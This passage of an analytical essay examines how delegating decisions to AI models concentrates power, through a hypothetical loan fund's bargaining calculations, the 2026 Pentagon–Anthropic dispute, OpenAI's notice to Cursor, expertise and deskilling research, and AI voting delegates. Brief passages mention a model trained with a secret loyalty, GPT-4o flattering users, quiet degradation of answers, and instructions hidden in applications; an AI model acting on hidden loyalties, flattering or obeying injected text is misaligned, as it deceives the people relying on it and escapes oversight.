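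The sociologist Stewart Clegg raised a more basic objection in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*. Critics had accused earlier theories of this type of neglecting power processes in organisations, and Clegg argued that the new one was open to similar criticism. This matters for the loan fund because somebody decided that every application would go through the model. If the engineers designed the workflow, their central position may be a result of their power as well as a source of it.

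### How much the holder could demand

Some assumed figures show how much a replacement is worth. Each day without lending costs the fund $20,000 in lost income and extra work. Moving to another provider's model takes 45 days, and re-tuning the fund's prompts, tests and connections costs $150,000. If the provider threatens to stop the model without notice, the fund would lose

45 × $20,000 + $150,000 = $1,050,000

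by refusing to give in. It would be better off meeting any demand below that amount.

Now let the fund have a fallback, meaning a tested way to go on deciding without its usual model. If the fallback takes three days to start and costs $50,000 to bring into use, refusal costs

3 × $20,000 + $50,000 = $110,000

and the provider's maximum demand falls by $940,000, or about 90 percent. Notice has a similar effect, because the fund can prepare while the old model is still running. In general,

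maximum demand = c × max(0, T − n) + S

where c is the daily cost of a stoppage, T the number of days needed to replace the model, n the days of notice and S the cost of switching.

| Arrangement | Days without lending | Cost of stoppage | Cost of switching | Maximum demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback, no notice | 45 | $900,000 | $150,000 | $1,050,000 |
| No fallback, 30 days' notice | 15 | $300,000 | $150,000 | $450,000 |
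| No fallback, 45 days' notice or more | 0 | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Fallback, no notice | 3 | $60,000 | $50,000 | $110,000 |
| Fallback, 3 days' notice or more | 0 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

A contract that requires 45 days' notice protects the fund almost as well as the fallback does, and may cost nothing. But it works only if the holder honours it, and a disgruntled engineer or an intruder who has stolen her password will give no notice.

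The calculation also assumes that every day of stoppage costs the same. The daily cost may be small at first, while applicants are willing to wait, but much higher by the thirtieth day, when they have gone to a bank. The calculation further assumes that the replacement is as good as the original. If it is worse, the fund loses more money for as long as it uses it. Finally, both sides must believe that the provider would carry out its threat and would make only one demand. If the members expect another demand next year, they will pay less now, since paying leaves them as exposed as before.

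The provider would probably not get the maximum, because it also loses something if the fund leaves. If the provider makes $30,000 in profit on the contract, a breakdown without a fallback would cost the two sides $1,080,000 together. If they evenly split what they save by avoiding a breakdown, each gains $540,000, so the fund pays $510,000. With the fallback, a breakdown would cost them $140,000 together, and an even split leaves the fund paying $40,000. Real negotiations don't follow such a neat rule, but having a fallback clearly improves the fund's bargaining position.

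The holder may also want something other than money. Suppose an engineer with sole access demands a loan for her brother's printing firm, on which the fund can expect to lose $60,000. The fund with a fallback would still save $50,000 by agreeing instead of using the fallback. It has an incentive to refuse if giving in would encourage others. But a fallback alone doesn't protect it against modest demands.

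A fallback needs upkeep, and its value depends on how likely the fund is to need it. If the members put the chance of a sudden stoppage at 5 percent a year, and would otherwise bear the full loss, they should be willing to spend up to $47,000 a year (5 percent of $940,000) on keeping the fallback ready. The fallback would also help in an accidental failure, which costs the fund as much per day as a deliberate one.

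### Cutting off and watching

A choke point gives its holder information as well as leverage. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman draw this distinction in *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), a study of how states exploit global networks. They argue that money, goods and information tend to flow through a few highly connected hubs because new participants attach themselves to whoever is already well connected, many services become more useful as more people join, and the central parties learn more than the others. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, and the states with authority over them can later use them for coercion.

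Such a state can limit or punish other parties' use of the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. Either requires legal authority over the hub and suitable domestic institutions. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies can do both through SWIFT, the messaging service that banks worldwide rely on to arrange transfers. On the internet, the United States can watch, but it lacks the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off.

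They distinguish this network power from the simpler case where one state relies on another for a good and has no substitute. A single loan fund and its provider are closer to the simpler case, which Emerson's theory covers. The hub is a better comparison when thousands of organisations send their decisions through the same few providers.

The distinction is still useful for the fund, because a fallback protects it against a stoppage but not against watching. Watching doesn't interrupt anything, so the fund might never start the fallback. The company that hosts the model receives every application, with the accounts and credit reports attached. A contract can forbid the company from using them, but the fund would struggle to verify that it complies. If the company did use them, it could learn which trades were failing, or which borrowers a rival lender should approach. If the fund also sends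 each application to a second provider to keep the fallback tested, two companies see the files.

A quiet change to the model's decisions gives the holder the same advantage, because a fallback helps only after somebody has noticed a reason to use it. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes a 2026 policy under which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, could degrade some answers to users who appeared to be training competing systems, without telling them. Researchers criticised the policy, and the company reversed it. Konwinski is campaigning for an openly run alternative to the big laboratories, and the policy had a narrow commercial target, but affected customers wouldn't have known that they had a reason to switch.

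### Chips, hosting, access and records

The loan fund's decisions rely on a chain of suppliers. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) find that such chains lack the redundancy and interchangeable parts that make failures easy to isolate and correct in other industries. Each supplier's power over the fund depends largely on how quickly its refusal would affect the fund and how quickly the fund could work around it.

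A cut in the supply of chips takes effect slowly. The model needs specialised processors, but those already in the data centre keep working if the manufacturer stops selling new ones. The fund would first see higher prices or slower service, and would have months to respond. A company that wants to train a new model is more exposed, since it may need many new chips before it can start. The manufacturer may therefore hold a choke point over the provider but not over the fund's daily lending.

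A cloud company can stop the model within minutes. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that nearly all AI deployments rely on infrastructure companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, for computing, storage and networks. The fund can move its copy of an open-weight model to another host if it has kept the files and settings somewhere else, but it can't do that with a closed model.

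Organisations use a closed model through an account, which the provider can suspend, restrict or make more expensive. Replacing the model takes time because organisations adapt to the one they use. Hopkins and colleagues note that applications built around one model's peculiarities can be costly to move, and that providers add to the cost by bundling developer tools and special features. In the loan fund example, this adaptation accounts for most of the 45 days and the $150,000.

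The fund's own records are easy to overlook. Its logs show which applications the model received, what it recommended, what people corrected and which borrowers repaid. The fund might also have tuning data, such as past cases with the answers it considers right. Losing these records wouldn't stop any lending, but the fund needs them to adapt another model and to check that its ranking is sound. If they exist only in the provider's account, and losing them doubles the replacement time to 90 days, the provider's maximum demand rises from $1.05 million to $1.95 million. A weekly copy on a machine that the fund's treasurer controls would prevent that increase and cost very little.

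These layers can also fail together. Hopkins and colleagues observe that the large infrastructure companies often supply the smaller services too, such as monitoring and deployment. One refusal stops both the fund's main model and its fallback if they run on the same cloud or need the same password to start.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic each tried to limit the other's power over it. The department had been using Claude since March 2025, under a usage policy written for government customers, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* notes that the two signed a $200 million contract that July. By Anthropic's account, the department insisted that September on having the model for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports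 that Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The two sides did not reach a deal.

On 4 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in notices sent under two procurement laws. Defence contractors could no longer use its products in their work for the department. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the government had never before publicly applied this label to an American company, and that Anthropic's executives said it could cost the company billions of dollars.

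Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with opposite results. In California, a federal judge blocked one of them on 26 March and struck it down in August, ruling that the department had violated the company's right to free speech. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

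The judges disagreed about whether a supplier's openly stated limits make it a risk. The majority in Washington relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the answer depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The test for control is similar, in that good intentions don't reduce a person's ability to change a model's decisions.

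The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the law doesn't treat a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions as this kind of risk. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found no articulable basis to believe Anthropic would sabotage its model and concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The Washington majority didn't dispute her conclusions, but held that the statute before it didn't require Anthropic to have a bad motive.

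Anthropic held a control point because it trains Claude and sets the terms of use. Whether this was also a choke point depends on how long the defence department could wait for a replacement. The Justice Department argued that the restrictions could disable military systems during operations, and nobody can replace a model in the middle of one. Given more time, the defence department could stop using Claude, and it began to remove the model from its workflows. The ruling of 25 September allowed it to continue, which suggests that it hadn't finished more than six months after the notices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the Justice Department's premise. He accepted that the military makes operational decisions and said that the exceptions he wanted concerned broad areas of use.

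The department had power over Anthropic mainly because it was an important buyer. Farrell and Newman would class this as market power, which a state gains from the size of the market it can close. The department's power also affected firms outside the dispute. A contractor that had built its defence work around Claude could no longer use it for that work because of a government order, even though Anthropic was willing to keep supplying it and the contractor had broken no terms. Such a firm needed a fallback as much as one that had quarrelled with its provider.

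### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor, a tool that helps programmers write code with a choice of AI models, nearly lost some of the best-known ones after SpaceX bought it in mid-August 2026. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply Cursor with models, and proposed to shut off access on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because other Elon Musk companies had violated contracts with it. OpenAI also said that it would give Cursor no new models in the meantime, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*.

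The shutoff never took effect. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed Cursor Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement gives Grok Build users access to OpenAI's GPT-6 models and includes stronger protections on how they use the models and the output. The companies didn't disclose the financial terms.

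OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest its contract provided for. A customer that needed 45 days to replace its model, like the loan fund, could have moved to another provider a month before the deadline. Cursor also offered models from other companies, so its users could have continued working, though perhaps with a model they liked less. OpenAI's power over Cursor therefore depended on how many users would have left without OpenAI's models.

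Neither side explained why OpenAI changed its mind. Clubic relays unconfirmed guesses from the technology site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX wanted to protect the value of a product it had just bought for $60 billion. Emerson's theory would predict a settlement if each side had that much to lose. The stronger protections suggest that OpenAI got something it wanted, but without seeing the terms, nobody outside the two companies can tell how much the threatened shutoff helped.

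Most customers are in a weaker position than SpaceX. OpenAI would have much less reason to resume negotiations with a small firm, even one with the same notice period.

### Whether competition and open-weight models remove the choke point

Several companies sell capable models, and anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight one. One view is that customers will therefore leave a provider that makes demands, so no provider can hold a choke point for long. Farrell and Newman's theory offers some support for this view, since they don't expect the network effects they describe in markets for commodities that many suppliers sell and that need no network infrastructure.

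Competition helps the fund only to the extent that it can switch providers in time. In the worked example, the provider could demand up to $1.05 million even if twenty rivals offered equally good models, because the fund would need 45 days to move to any of them. The fund has fitted its prompts and tests to its current model, so switching is likely to take some time even if the new model is just as good. The fund can shorten the delay by keeping its rules and test cases in a form that any model can use, and by running some old applications through a second model each month. Together, these steps in effect give it a fallback.

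Open-weight models offer stronger protection. Once the fund has downloaded the weights, the developer can't withdraw that copy. If the fund also runs the model on its own machines, no provider sees its applications. But open-weight models may be less capable. Konwinski describes the most capable models as increasingly concentrated in a few closed laboratories.

How much a gap in quality matters depends on the task. An open-weight model that is about as good as the best closed models were a year ago can take over any job those models did well enough. Ranking applications from bakeries and cycle shops may well be such a job. Defending a bank's software against attackers who use the newest models is less likely to be one, because last year's standard may no longer be enough.

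Even a small gap in performance adds to the fund's exposure. Suppose the open-weight fallback chooses slightly worse borrowers, which costs the fund $1,000 a day, and the fund uses it only until it has adapted another closed model. The fund loses $60,000 from three days without lending, pays $50,000 to start the fallback, loses $42,000 from 42 days of worse decisions and then pays $150,000 for the permanent move. The total of $302,000 is nearly three times the $110,000 in the earlier calculation, which assumed that the fund could stay with its fallback, but less than a third of $1.05 million.

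Hosting costs can decide whether the protection is worth having. If computers for a permanently running standby cost a hypothetical $10,000 a month, the fund would spend $120,000 a year to reduce a possible loss by $940,000. This is worthwhile only if the chance of a sudden stoppage is above about 13 percent a year, or higher still if the standby makes worse decisions. Renting the computers only when needed would be much cheaper, but the fund would then rely on a cloud company having enough free that day. Using the open-weight model for all lending avoids paying for two systems, but the fund would have to accept the model's lower quality every day and would still need a plan for when its own machines fail.

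Rival suppliers may also share a weakness. Two providers that rent machines from the same cloud company can both stop working if that company has a fault, and a government can restrict several providers with one order. A fund that wants independent alternatives has to check who hosts them, which country's laws apply to them and who in its own office can start them.

An open-weight model also makes the fund more dependent on its own engineers. The provider can no longer cut off lending, but the engineers now maintain the weights and the machines as well as the system prompt and permissions. If only one of them knows how to restart the model after a failure, she holds a choke point that no competing provider can remove.

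## Specialised expertise as a source of power

The only engineer who can restart the loan fund's model could give up that choke point by writing the steps on one page. Much of what the engineers know is harder to hand over. They can often tell why a new version ranks cafés lower, and which edit would correct that without causing another problem. This knowledge gives them influence even if they never threaten to withhold it, because other people act on what they say.

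The argument that expertise concentrates power has three premises:

1. The organisation depends on the model for its decisions.
2. Only a few people can find out why the model decides as it does, or change it.
3. Everybody else lacks the knowledge to judge what those few say about it.

If all three hold, the few gain influence that no rule gave them. Suppose approvals for cafés fall by half after an update. The engineers tell the members that the model has detected a real rise in café failures, and that re-tuning it would cost $40,000. Both statements may be true, but the engineers might also make them to hide a mistake or avoid a tedious job, and the members can't tell the difference. They vote to leave the model alone, as the engineers advised.

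Depending on an expert doesn't always have this effect. A household may rely on the only plumber in town, but it can see whether the tap still drips. Lending gives much poorer feedback, because a bad loan can take a year or more to fail and the fund never learns whether the cafés it rejected would have repaid. The members' inability to judge therefore matters most to the argument. A member who could rerun old applications and interpret the results would still need the engineers for repairs, but she wouldn't have to take their word for what was wrong.

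### Party officials and maintenance workers

Sociologists observed versions of this pattern long before computers. In *Political Parties* (1911), Robert Michels studied socialist parties, above all Germany's Social Democrats, because they professed to oppose rule by a few. A mass party can't settle its daily business in a general meeting, so it appoints officials. The officials learn to run the finances, newspapers and negotiations, and ordinary members, who have jobs and little time, come to depend on them. Michels concluded that a small group ends up ruling every large organisation, a principle he called the iron law of oligarchy.

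The fund's members also have jobs and little time, and their engineers learn things while working for the fund that the members don't. But Michels's officials held visible posts and needed followers to keep them, whereas the engineers don't need followers, and many members may not know their names. This makes the engineers harder to watch, but easier to remove because they have no newspaper or loyal supporters to defend them.

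In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of his 1964 book on French bureaucracy, Michel Crozier objected to the fatalism of Michels and later pessimists. He thought they shared a crude picture of people as simply doing what the system requires. In his account, people at every level pursue their own strategies and bargain with whatever they have.

Crozier's best-known example comes from the factories of the French state tobacco monopoly. Rules prescribed nearly every task, and seniority determined who got which job, so supervisors had few favours to grant. But machines still broke down, and only the dozen or so maintenance workers in each workshop, who had passed difficult practical tests, could repair them. After a long stoppage, production workers could face harder work or a move to another post. Supervisors didn't know enough to check the repairs. Written maintenance instructions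 had disappeared from the factories, and the maintenance workers passed on what they knew by word of mouth.

Crozier argues that whoever controls a source of uncertainty has power over the people it affects, and that this power grows as other sources of uncertainty disappear. Experts are therefore strongest in an organisation that regulates everything except their own work. Their privileges cause resentment, which leads to demands for more rules and central control. Those rules and controls give even more power to the experts who control the remaining uncertainty.

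The loan fund could follow the same course. Once it has automated its payments, fixed its lending criteria and replaced its loan officers, the model's behaviour may be the main thing left that nobody can predict. If the members respond to a suspicious loan by adding more automatic rules, they will need the engineers to write those rules.

The comparison fails in one important respect. Everyone in a tobacco factory could see that a machine had stopped, but a model that ranks applicants badly keeps producing rankings. Like the maintenance workers, an engineer can decide how quickly work resumes, but an engineer can also change what the organisation decides without anyone noticing. The engineers are weaker in other ways, because they lack the job security that workers had in a French state monopoly, and the fund can hire an outside firm to read their prompts. Crozier cautioned that his data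 were specifically French.

People who work with AI also keep some of their know-how to themselves. Researchers from Tel Aviv University spent almost a year observing Natural Intelligence, a marketing company. The company's technology chief says in Globes' *How AI can save employees 5-20 hours work per week* that employees were reluctant to share their prompts or copy other people's. Lior Zalmanson, who heads the university's AI lab, says employees generally fear that sharing knowledge will make them expendable. But he gives more weight to embarrassment, since people treat the tool as an intimate adviser and aren't sure they want colleagues to learn from what they typed. So know-how can stay with a few people even if none of them is trying to gain power.

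### Filtering reports and writing the rules

Specialists can also influence decisions by choosing what to tell the people who make them. In *Information Control as a Power Resource* (1972), Andrew Pettigrew described how a British company chose a new computer. One manager was the link between the board and both the technical staff and the manufacturers. He preferred one manufacturer and passed the board more favourable information about it than about its rivals. The board formally made the decision, and it chose the manufacturer he preferred.

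The fund's engineers are in a similar position when they report on how well the model is working. They choose which months to compare and which errors count as serious. But the manager in Pettigrew's study had to influence only one purchase, and he competed with colleagues who backed other manufacturers and could have exposed him. The fund's engineers report regularly and may have no rivals. If they let the model draft the report, it will be describing its own errors.

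Specialists can lose this advantage when executives understand the subject well enough to ask why a report leaves something out. Pettigrew (1974) noted in *The Influence Process Between Specialists and Executives* that specialists were increasingly worried about their credibility with executives, partly because line managers had received better technical training.

Automation also moves discretion from the people who handle cases to those who design the system. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this shift in Dutch public agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials at first dealt with cases face to face and used their judgement. Later they filled in screens that guided their decisions, and eventually computers handled routine cases with almost no official involved. The remaining discretion belonged to the system designers,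 legal policy staff and IT experts who turned the law into software. A programmer who had to define "income" or "living away from home" could settle thousands of cases at once, as the fund's engineer did when she defined "young business".

The Dutch systems applied explicit rules, so an auditor who could read the code could find the line that refused a grant. Nobody can do this with the weights of a language model, which strengthens the engineers' position relative to the members but also makes the effects of the engineers' own edits harder to foresee. The engineers also share the designer's role with the provider, a private company that has no duty to the fund's members beyond its contract.

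### Computer experts who gained little power

Scarce computer knowledge may not be enough to confer power. If it were, computer departments should have become dominant decades ago. In *Organizational Power and the Information Services Department*, Lucas (1983) compared five departments in 40 manufacturing plants, and his findings did not support his hypotheses about how much power the information-processing department had.

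The historian Thomas Haigh describes how corporate specialists in administrative methods, known as "systems men", hoped in the 1950s to become powerful general advisers to management. They later presented the computer as a "management information system" that they should run. They sought to replace accountants as the main agents of managerial control, but the systems they promised proved impossible to build.

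Both cases fit the argument if these organisations didn't depend on the computer for their main decisions. The systems men were claiming authority based on machines that didn't yet work. A plant in 1983 could probably keep producing for a while if its computer broke down, though Lucas's results alone can't show that this was why his hypotheses failed. An AI-run organisation does depend on its models for its main decisions, but these cases are still a reason not to infer power from technical knowledge alone.

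### When people stop practising

Delegation can widen the gap between experts and everyone else. When the fund adopts its model, several members may still know how to assess a bakery's accounts. Five years later, some of them have left and the others are out of practice, while the newest members have never assessed an application.

The most direct evidence of such a loss comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. From then on, whether an endoscopist used AI depended on the date of the examination. The study compared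 examinations without AI in the three months before and after the introduction. The 19 endoscopists were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

Before the tool was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The drop of six percentage points, or about one patient in 17, has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true drop could be small or very large.

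The study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. It compared periods before and after AI was introduced, and no centres were randomly assigned to remain without it. The centres also carried out far more examinations after the introduction, 1,382 in all, so the endoscopists may have been busier or more tired. The detection rate with AI was 25.3 percent, lower than the rate without AI before the introduction, even though the tool is supposed to help. Something else may therefore have changed, such as the mix of patients. A loss of skill remains a plausible explanation, but three months is too short to tell whether it would last, or whether the endoscopists had merely become less attentive when the tool was off.

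*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, tested whether using AI keeps people from acquiring skills. In the experiment, 52 mostly junior programmers completed tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to supervise a model. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who let it write the code. The experiment covered one short session, so it can't show how far those who learned less would catch up at work.

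The American Association for Physician Leadership's *AI Adoption Is Overloading Your Middle Managers* describes a typical manager, a composite drawn from interviews in consulting firms, who checks AI-generated client work for errors and coaches a junior analyst who has never built a slide presentation from scratch. She can find the errors because she learned to do the work herself, but it is less clear who will replace her. Martin Gonzalez of Google DeepMind, quoted in The Business Times' *AI may boost individual productivity but undermine workplace innovation*, says new employees now ask chatbots questions they would once have asked managers or colleagues, which may also cut them off from what older staff know.

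Even a moderate loss of skill can protect a dishonest expert. Suppose an engineer tilts five loans a year towards her friends, and a member checks each loan with a probability of one in five. If he recognises a tilted loan four times out of five when he checks it, the chance that he catches at least one during the year is

1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.8)⁵ = 58 percent

If he recognises only one in five because he lacks practice, the chance falls to 18 percent. To raise it back to 58 percent, he would have to check four loans in five, which would use up much of the time the fund hoped to save.

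How often this happens in organisations is unknown. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno find almost no systematic research on how repeatedly delegating to language models affects people's ability to deliberate for themselves. They also point out that reliance varies, since some people reject a machine's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

### When expertise becomes cheap

AI may also weaken specialists by giving everyone else some of their abilities. In Computer Weekly's *Why AI Is shifting power left*, Yoav Ziv argues that legal, IT and procurement departments have owed much of their influence to the fact that nobody else could do their work properly, so colleagues had to go through them. Now a product manager can draft a contract with AI and a marketing team can translate its own material, which makes it harder for specialists to claim that only they can do the work. Ziv compares this with software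 testing, where central teams stopped being daily gatekeepers once programmers began testing their own code earlier.

The same reasoning applies to the engineers who run a model that makes an organisation's decisions. A member of the loan fund who can't program could give the system prompt to another company's model and ask what "young business" means in it. She could have that model write a program that reruns last month's applications under the old and new definitions, and a third model could check the program. Ten years ago she would have needed to hire someone to do this. If a hundred members can each do it in an evening, the engineers can no longer rely on being the only people who understand the system.

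Crozier's theory supports this view. He held that experts keep their independence only as long as nobody can reduce their own task to rules. In his 1964 book he also described the expert's success as self-defeating, because an expert who masters a problem makes it possible for others to solve it by following a procedure. A good AI assistant could speed up that process, as if every production worker in the tobacco factories had been given the missing repair manual and someone to explain it.

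Early evidence from software development supports this. *Less managing and more doing*, in Business Report, describes a study of 50,000 developers who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The study found that they spent more of their effort writing code and less on project management. Less-skilled developers benefited most, and could fill gaps in their knowledge without asking managers for help. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also accept that AI can widen access to expertise and improve poor decisions, especially where professionals are unavailable or too expensive.

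Ziv runs a company that sells AI services, and his article offers examples rather than measurements. His examples still leave specialists with an important role. The testing teams stopped inspecting every piece of code and instead defined the standards and built the automated checks, and he expects lawyers and IT departments to set guardrails in the same way. Handing over the routine work may disperse power in an organisation where people use AI to do their own work. But where a model makes the decisions, the specialists who set its standards and guardrails determine what it decides, so they lose little power by giving up the routine work.

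### Tools for managers and tools for colleagues

Whether a technology spreads authority depends partly on whose work it makes easier. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* (Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam, 2026) distinguishes tools that help managers supervise more people from tools that help colleagues coordinate without a manager. Monitoring software helps managers supervise, while shared planning software reduces the need for supervision by letting colleagues see each other's tasks and settle conflicts directly.

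Tools that reduce the need for supervision and tools that let each manager supervise more people can both reduce the number of managers, so they are hard to tell apart on an organisation chart. If monitoring software lets one manager watch twenty loan officers instead of ten, a bank can dismiss half its managers without giving the officers any more freedom. Gulati and colleagues argue that only tools that reduce the need for supervision reliably move decisions down to staff. Finding out which kind a company has adopted therefore requires checking who makes decisions as well as how many managers remain.

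They tested this on 3,017 listed US companies between 2010 and 2019, comparing changes at companies that adopted one of three planning tools (Jira, Smartsheet or Clarizen) with changes at other companies over the same period. Adopters reduced the share of managers in their workforce by 3.2 percent, which would take a company from 20 managers per 100 employees to about 19.4. Their job advertisements for non-managers also contained 5 to 7 percent more words associated with working independently or with peers.

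The effects are modest, and the measures are indirect. A company can advertise for independent people without giving them any authority. The count of managers covers only the two most senior of four levels and leaves out first-line supervisors. Companies also chose whether to adopt the tools, so those already becoming less hierarchical may have been more likely to buy them. None of the three tools made the company's decisions.

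A model that approves loans takes decisions away from both loan officers and their managers, and the people who can change those decisions are the engineers and the model's provider. The bank may need fewer managers, but its loan officers don't gain the authority that the managers lose. The officers could gain that authority if they used the same model to check each other's assessments and kept the decision themselves.

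Reports that companies are becoming flatter are weak evidence of where power goes. In a Korn Ferry survey of 15,000 people, around 41 percent of employees said their companies had cut management layers the year before (Fortune, 2026). In a Conference Board survey of 775 leaders, 38 percent expected fewer middle managers, but only 4 percent expected fewer top executives (*AI is changing leadership faster than organisations are adapting*, IT-Online, 2026). If these expectations are right, organisations will lose many of the people who know how the work is done and could check a model's decisions, while the top of the hierarchy stays much the same.

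### Which skills stay scarce

Using a model is becoming a common skill because people can give it instructions in ordinary language, but the skill to use it well may spread more slowly. In One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap*, Ethan Mollick relays executives' accounts that a few teams of two or three people in almost every company have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI, and that this has led to political infighting. These accounts are anecdotal, but they suggest that a few people can get far ahead even when everyone has access to the same tool.

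Evaluating a model that makes decisions is harder than using one. If the model approves loans, the evaluator needs to know what a good loan looks like, which past cases make a fair test, and how a model can do well on a test but badly afterwards. Even OpenAI had no specific test for flattery when it released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Another model can suggest and run tests, but someone still has to judge whether they measure the right thing. When the Conference Board surveyed leaders on which leadership skills AI makes more important, 40 percent chose knowing when human judgement should override AI, which tied for first place with continuous AI literacy. This suggests that the skill is in demand, but it doesn't show how few people have it.

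Some parts of tuning are becoming easier. Anyone with access can rewrite a system prompt, and an AI assistant can propose a better one. But whoever rewrites it must show that the new version improves decisions across thousands of cases, which again requires skill in evaluation. Changing the weights of a closed model also requires the provider's permission, however skilled the operator's staff are.

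Security may remain the scarcest of these skills, because it involves opponents who adapt. The fund has to stop applicants from hiding instructions for the AI in their business plans and intruders from using an engineer's password. AI can help with both, but it can also help the attackers. The members will struggle to judge how well the defences work, because a year without a detected attack could mean either that the defences worked or that nobody noticed an intrusion.

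A field experiment suggests that AI can increase demand for specialists. According to Innovative Human Capital, Phanish Puranam and colleagues (2026) found that employees who received an AI system customised with their organisation's knowledge became more central to its networks of collaboration and knowledge-sharing. Generalists' productivity rose more, but specialists saw a larger increase in colleagues turning to them for knowledge. Being consulted more often doesn't necessarily give specialists power, and these organisations had not handed their decisions to a model. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that colleagues stop needing experts once they have a capable assistant.

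The argument that AI makes expertise easier to obtain is strongest for drafting, explaining and routine analysis, where people can see fairly quickly whether the result is good enough. It is weaker for judging a system that makes thousands of decisions with delayed or hidden consequences. AI can help an organisation's members question their engineers, but the members need enough knowledge to choose the questions and recognise an evasive answer.

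Unclear rules add to the engineers' influence. In the Conference Board survey, 37 percent of leaders said ownership of AI-related leadership decisions was inconsistent or unclear in their organisations. If nobody has settled who may redefine "young business", the person who knows how to edit the prompt will probably do it. The problem may lessen with experience, since 85 percent of organisations with highly integrated AI reported clear ownership or formal governance, compared with 26 percent of those still exploring AI. But the leaders were describing their own organisations, and a named owner who can't evaluate the model will still depend on the people who can.

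## When many votes come from one model

Learning enough to question the engineers takes effort, so a member of the loan fund could let a model vote for her instead. Suppose 20 of the 100 members separately sign up for an AI delegate, which reads proposals and votes on a member's behalf. If all 20 delegates run on the same model, start from the same standard instructions and read the same documents, they will nearly always vote the same way. The fund then has a bloc of 20 votes, but its register still lists 20 members with one vote each.

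### A bloc that nobody owns

A person who bought 20 votes would lose money if the fund made bad loans, but nobody has paid for the model's bloc. Each of the 20 members can also take their vote back, though they will probably do so only if they notice a problem.

The bloc may not have a leader either. If the model favours cautious lending, it will pull 20 votes towards caution without anyone choosing that, much as GPT-4o came to flatter its users. But two companies could direct those votes without owning any of them. The company that runs the delegates could edit their standard instructions, and the model's provider could retrain it or even give it a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group.

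Buying that much influence is usually expensive. Falk, Pathan and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Blockchain Governance* what an outsider would have had to spend on governance tokens to change vote results at Aave, Compound, Lido and Uniswap, four large DAOs that run financial services on Ethereum. For most proposals, the price was hundreds of millions of dollars. That price protects a DAO against a buyer, but not against someone who can edit a delegate that token-holders already use. Cryptocurrency exchanges are in a similar position to someone with that access. Messias, Pahari and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Blockchain Governance* that exchanges hold tokens for their customers and could vote with them without the customers' knowledge, although they typically promise not to.

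Human delegates sometimes vote against their own side. When Uniswap voted on whether to expand to another blockchain, the venture capital firm a16z opposed the plan and lost, and Falk and colleagues report that several of a16z's own delegates voted for it. Twenty copies of one model with the same instructions are unlikely to disagree like this.

### How often a bloc decides the result

A proposal at the loan fund needs 51 yes votes out of 100. Suppose everyone outside the bloc votes at random, with an even chance of yes or no, and independently of the others. The bloc is decisive if the proposal would pass with its support and fail without it. For a bloc of b members, this happens when the other 100 − b members cast at least 51 − b yes votes but no more than 50. The probability is

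P(b) = Σ C(100 − b, y) / 2^(100 − b), summed over y from 51 − b to 50

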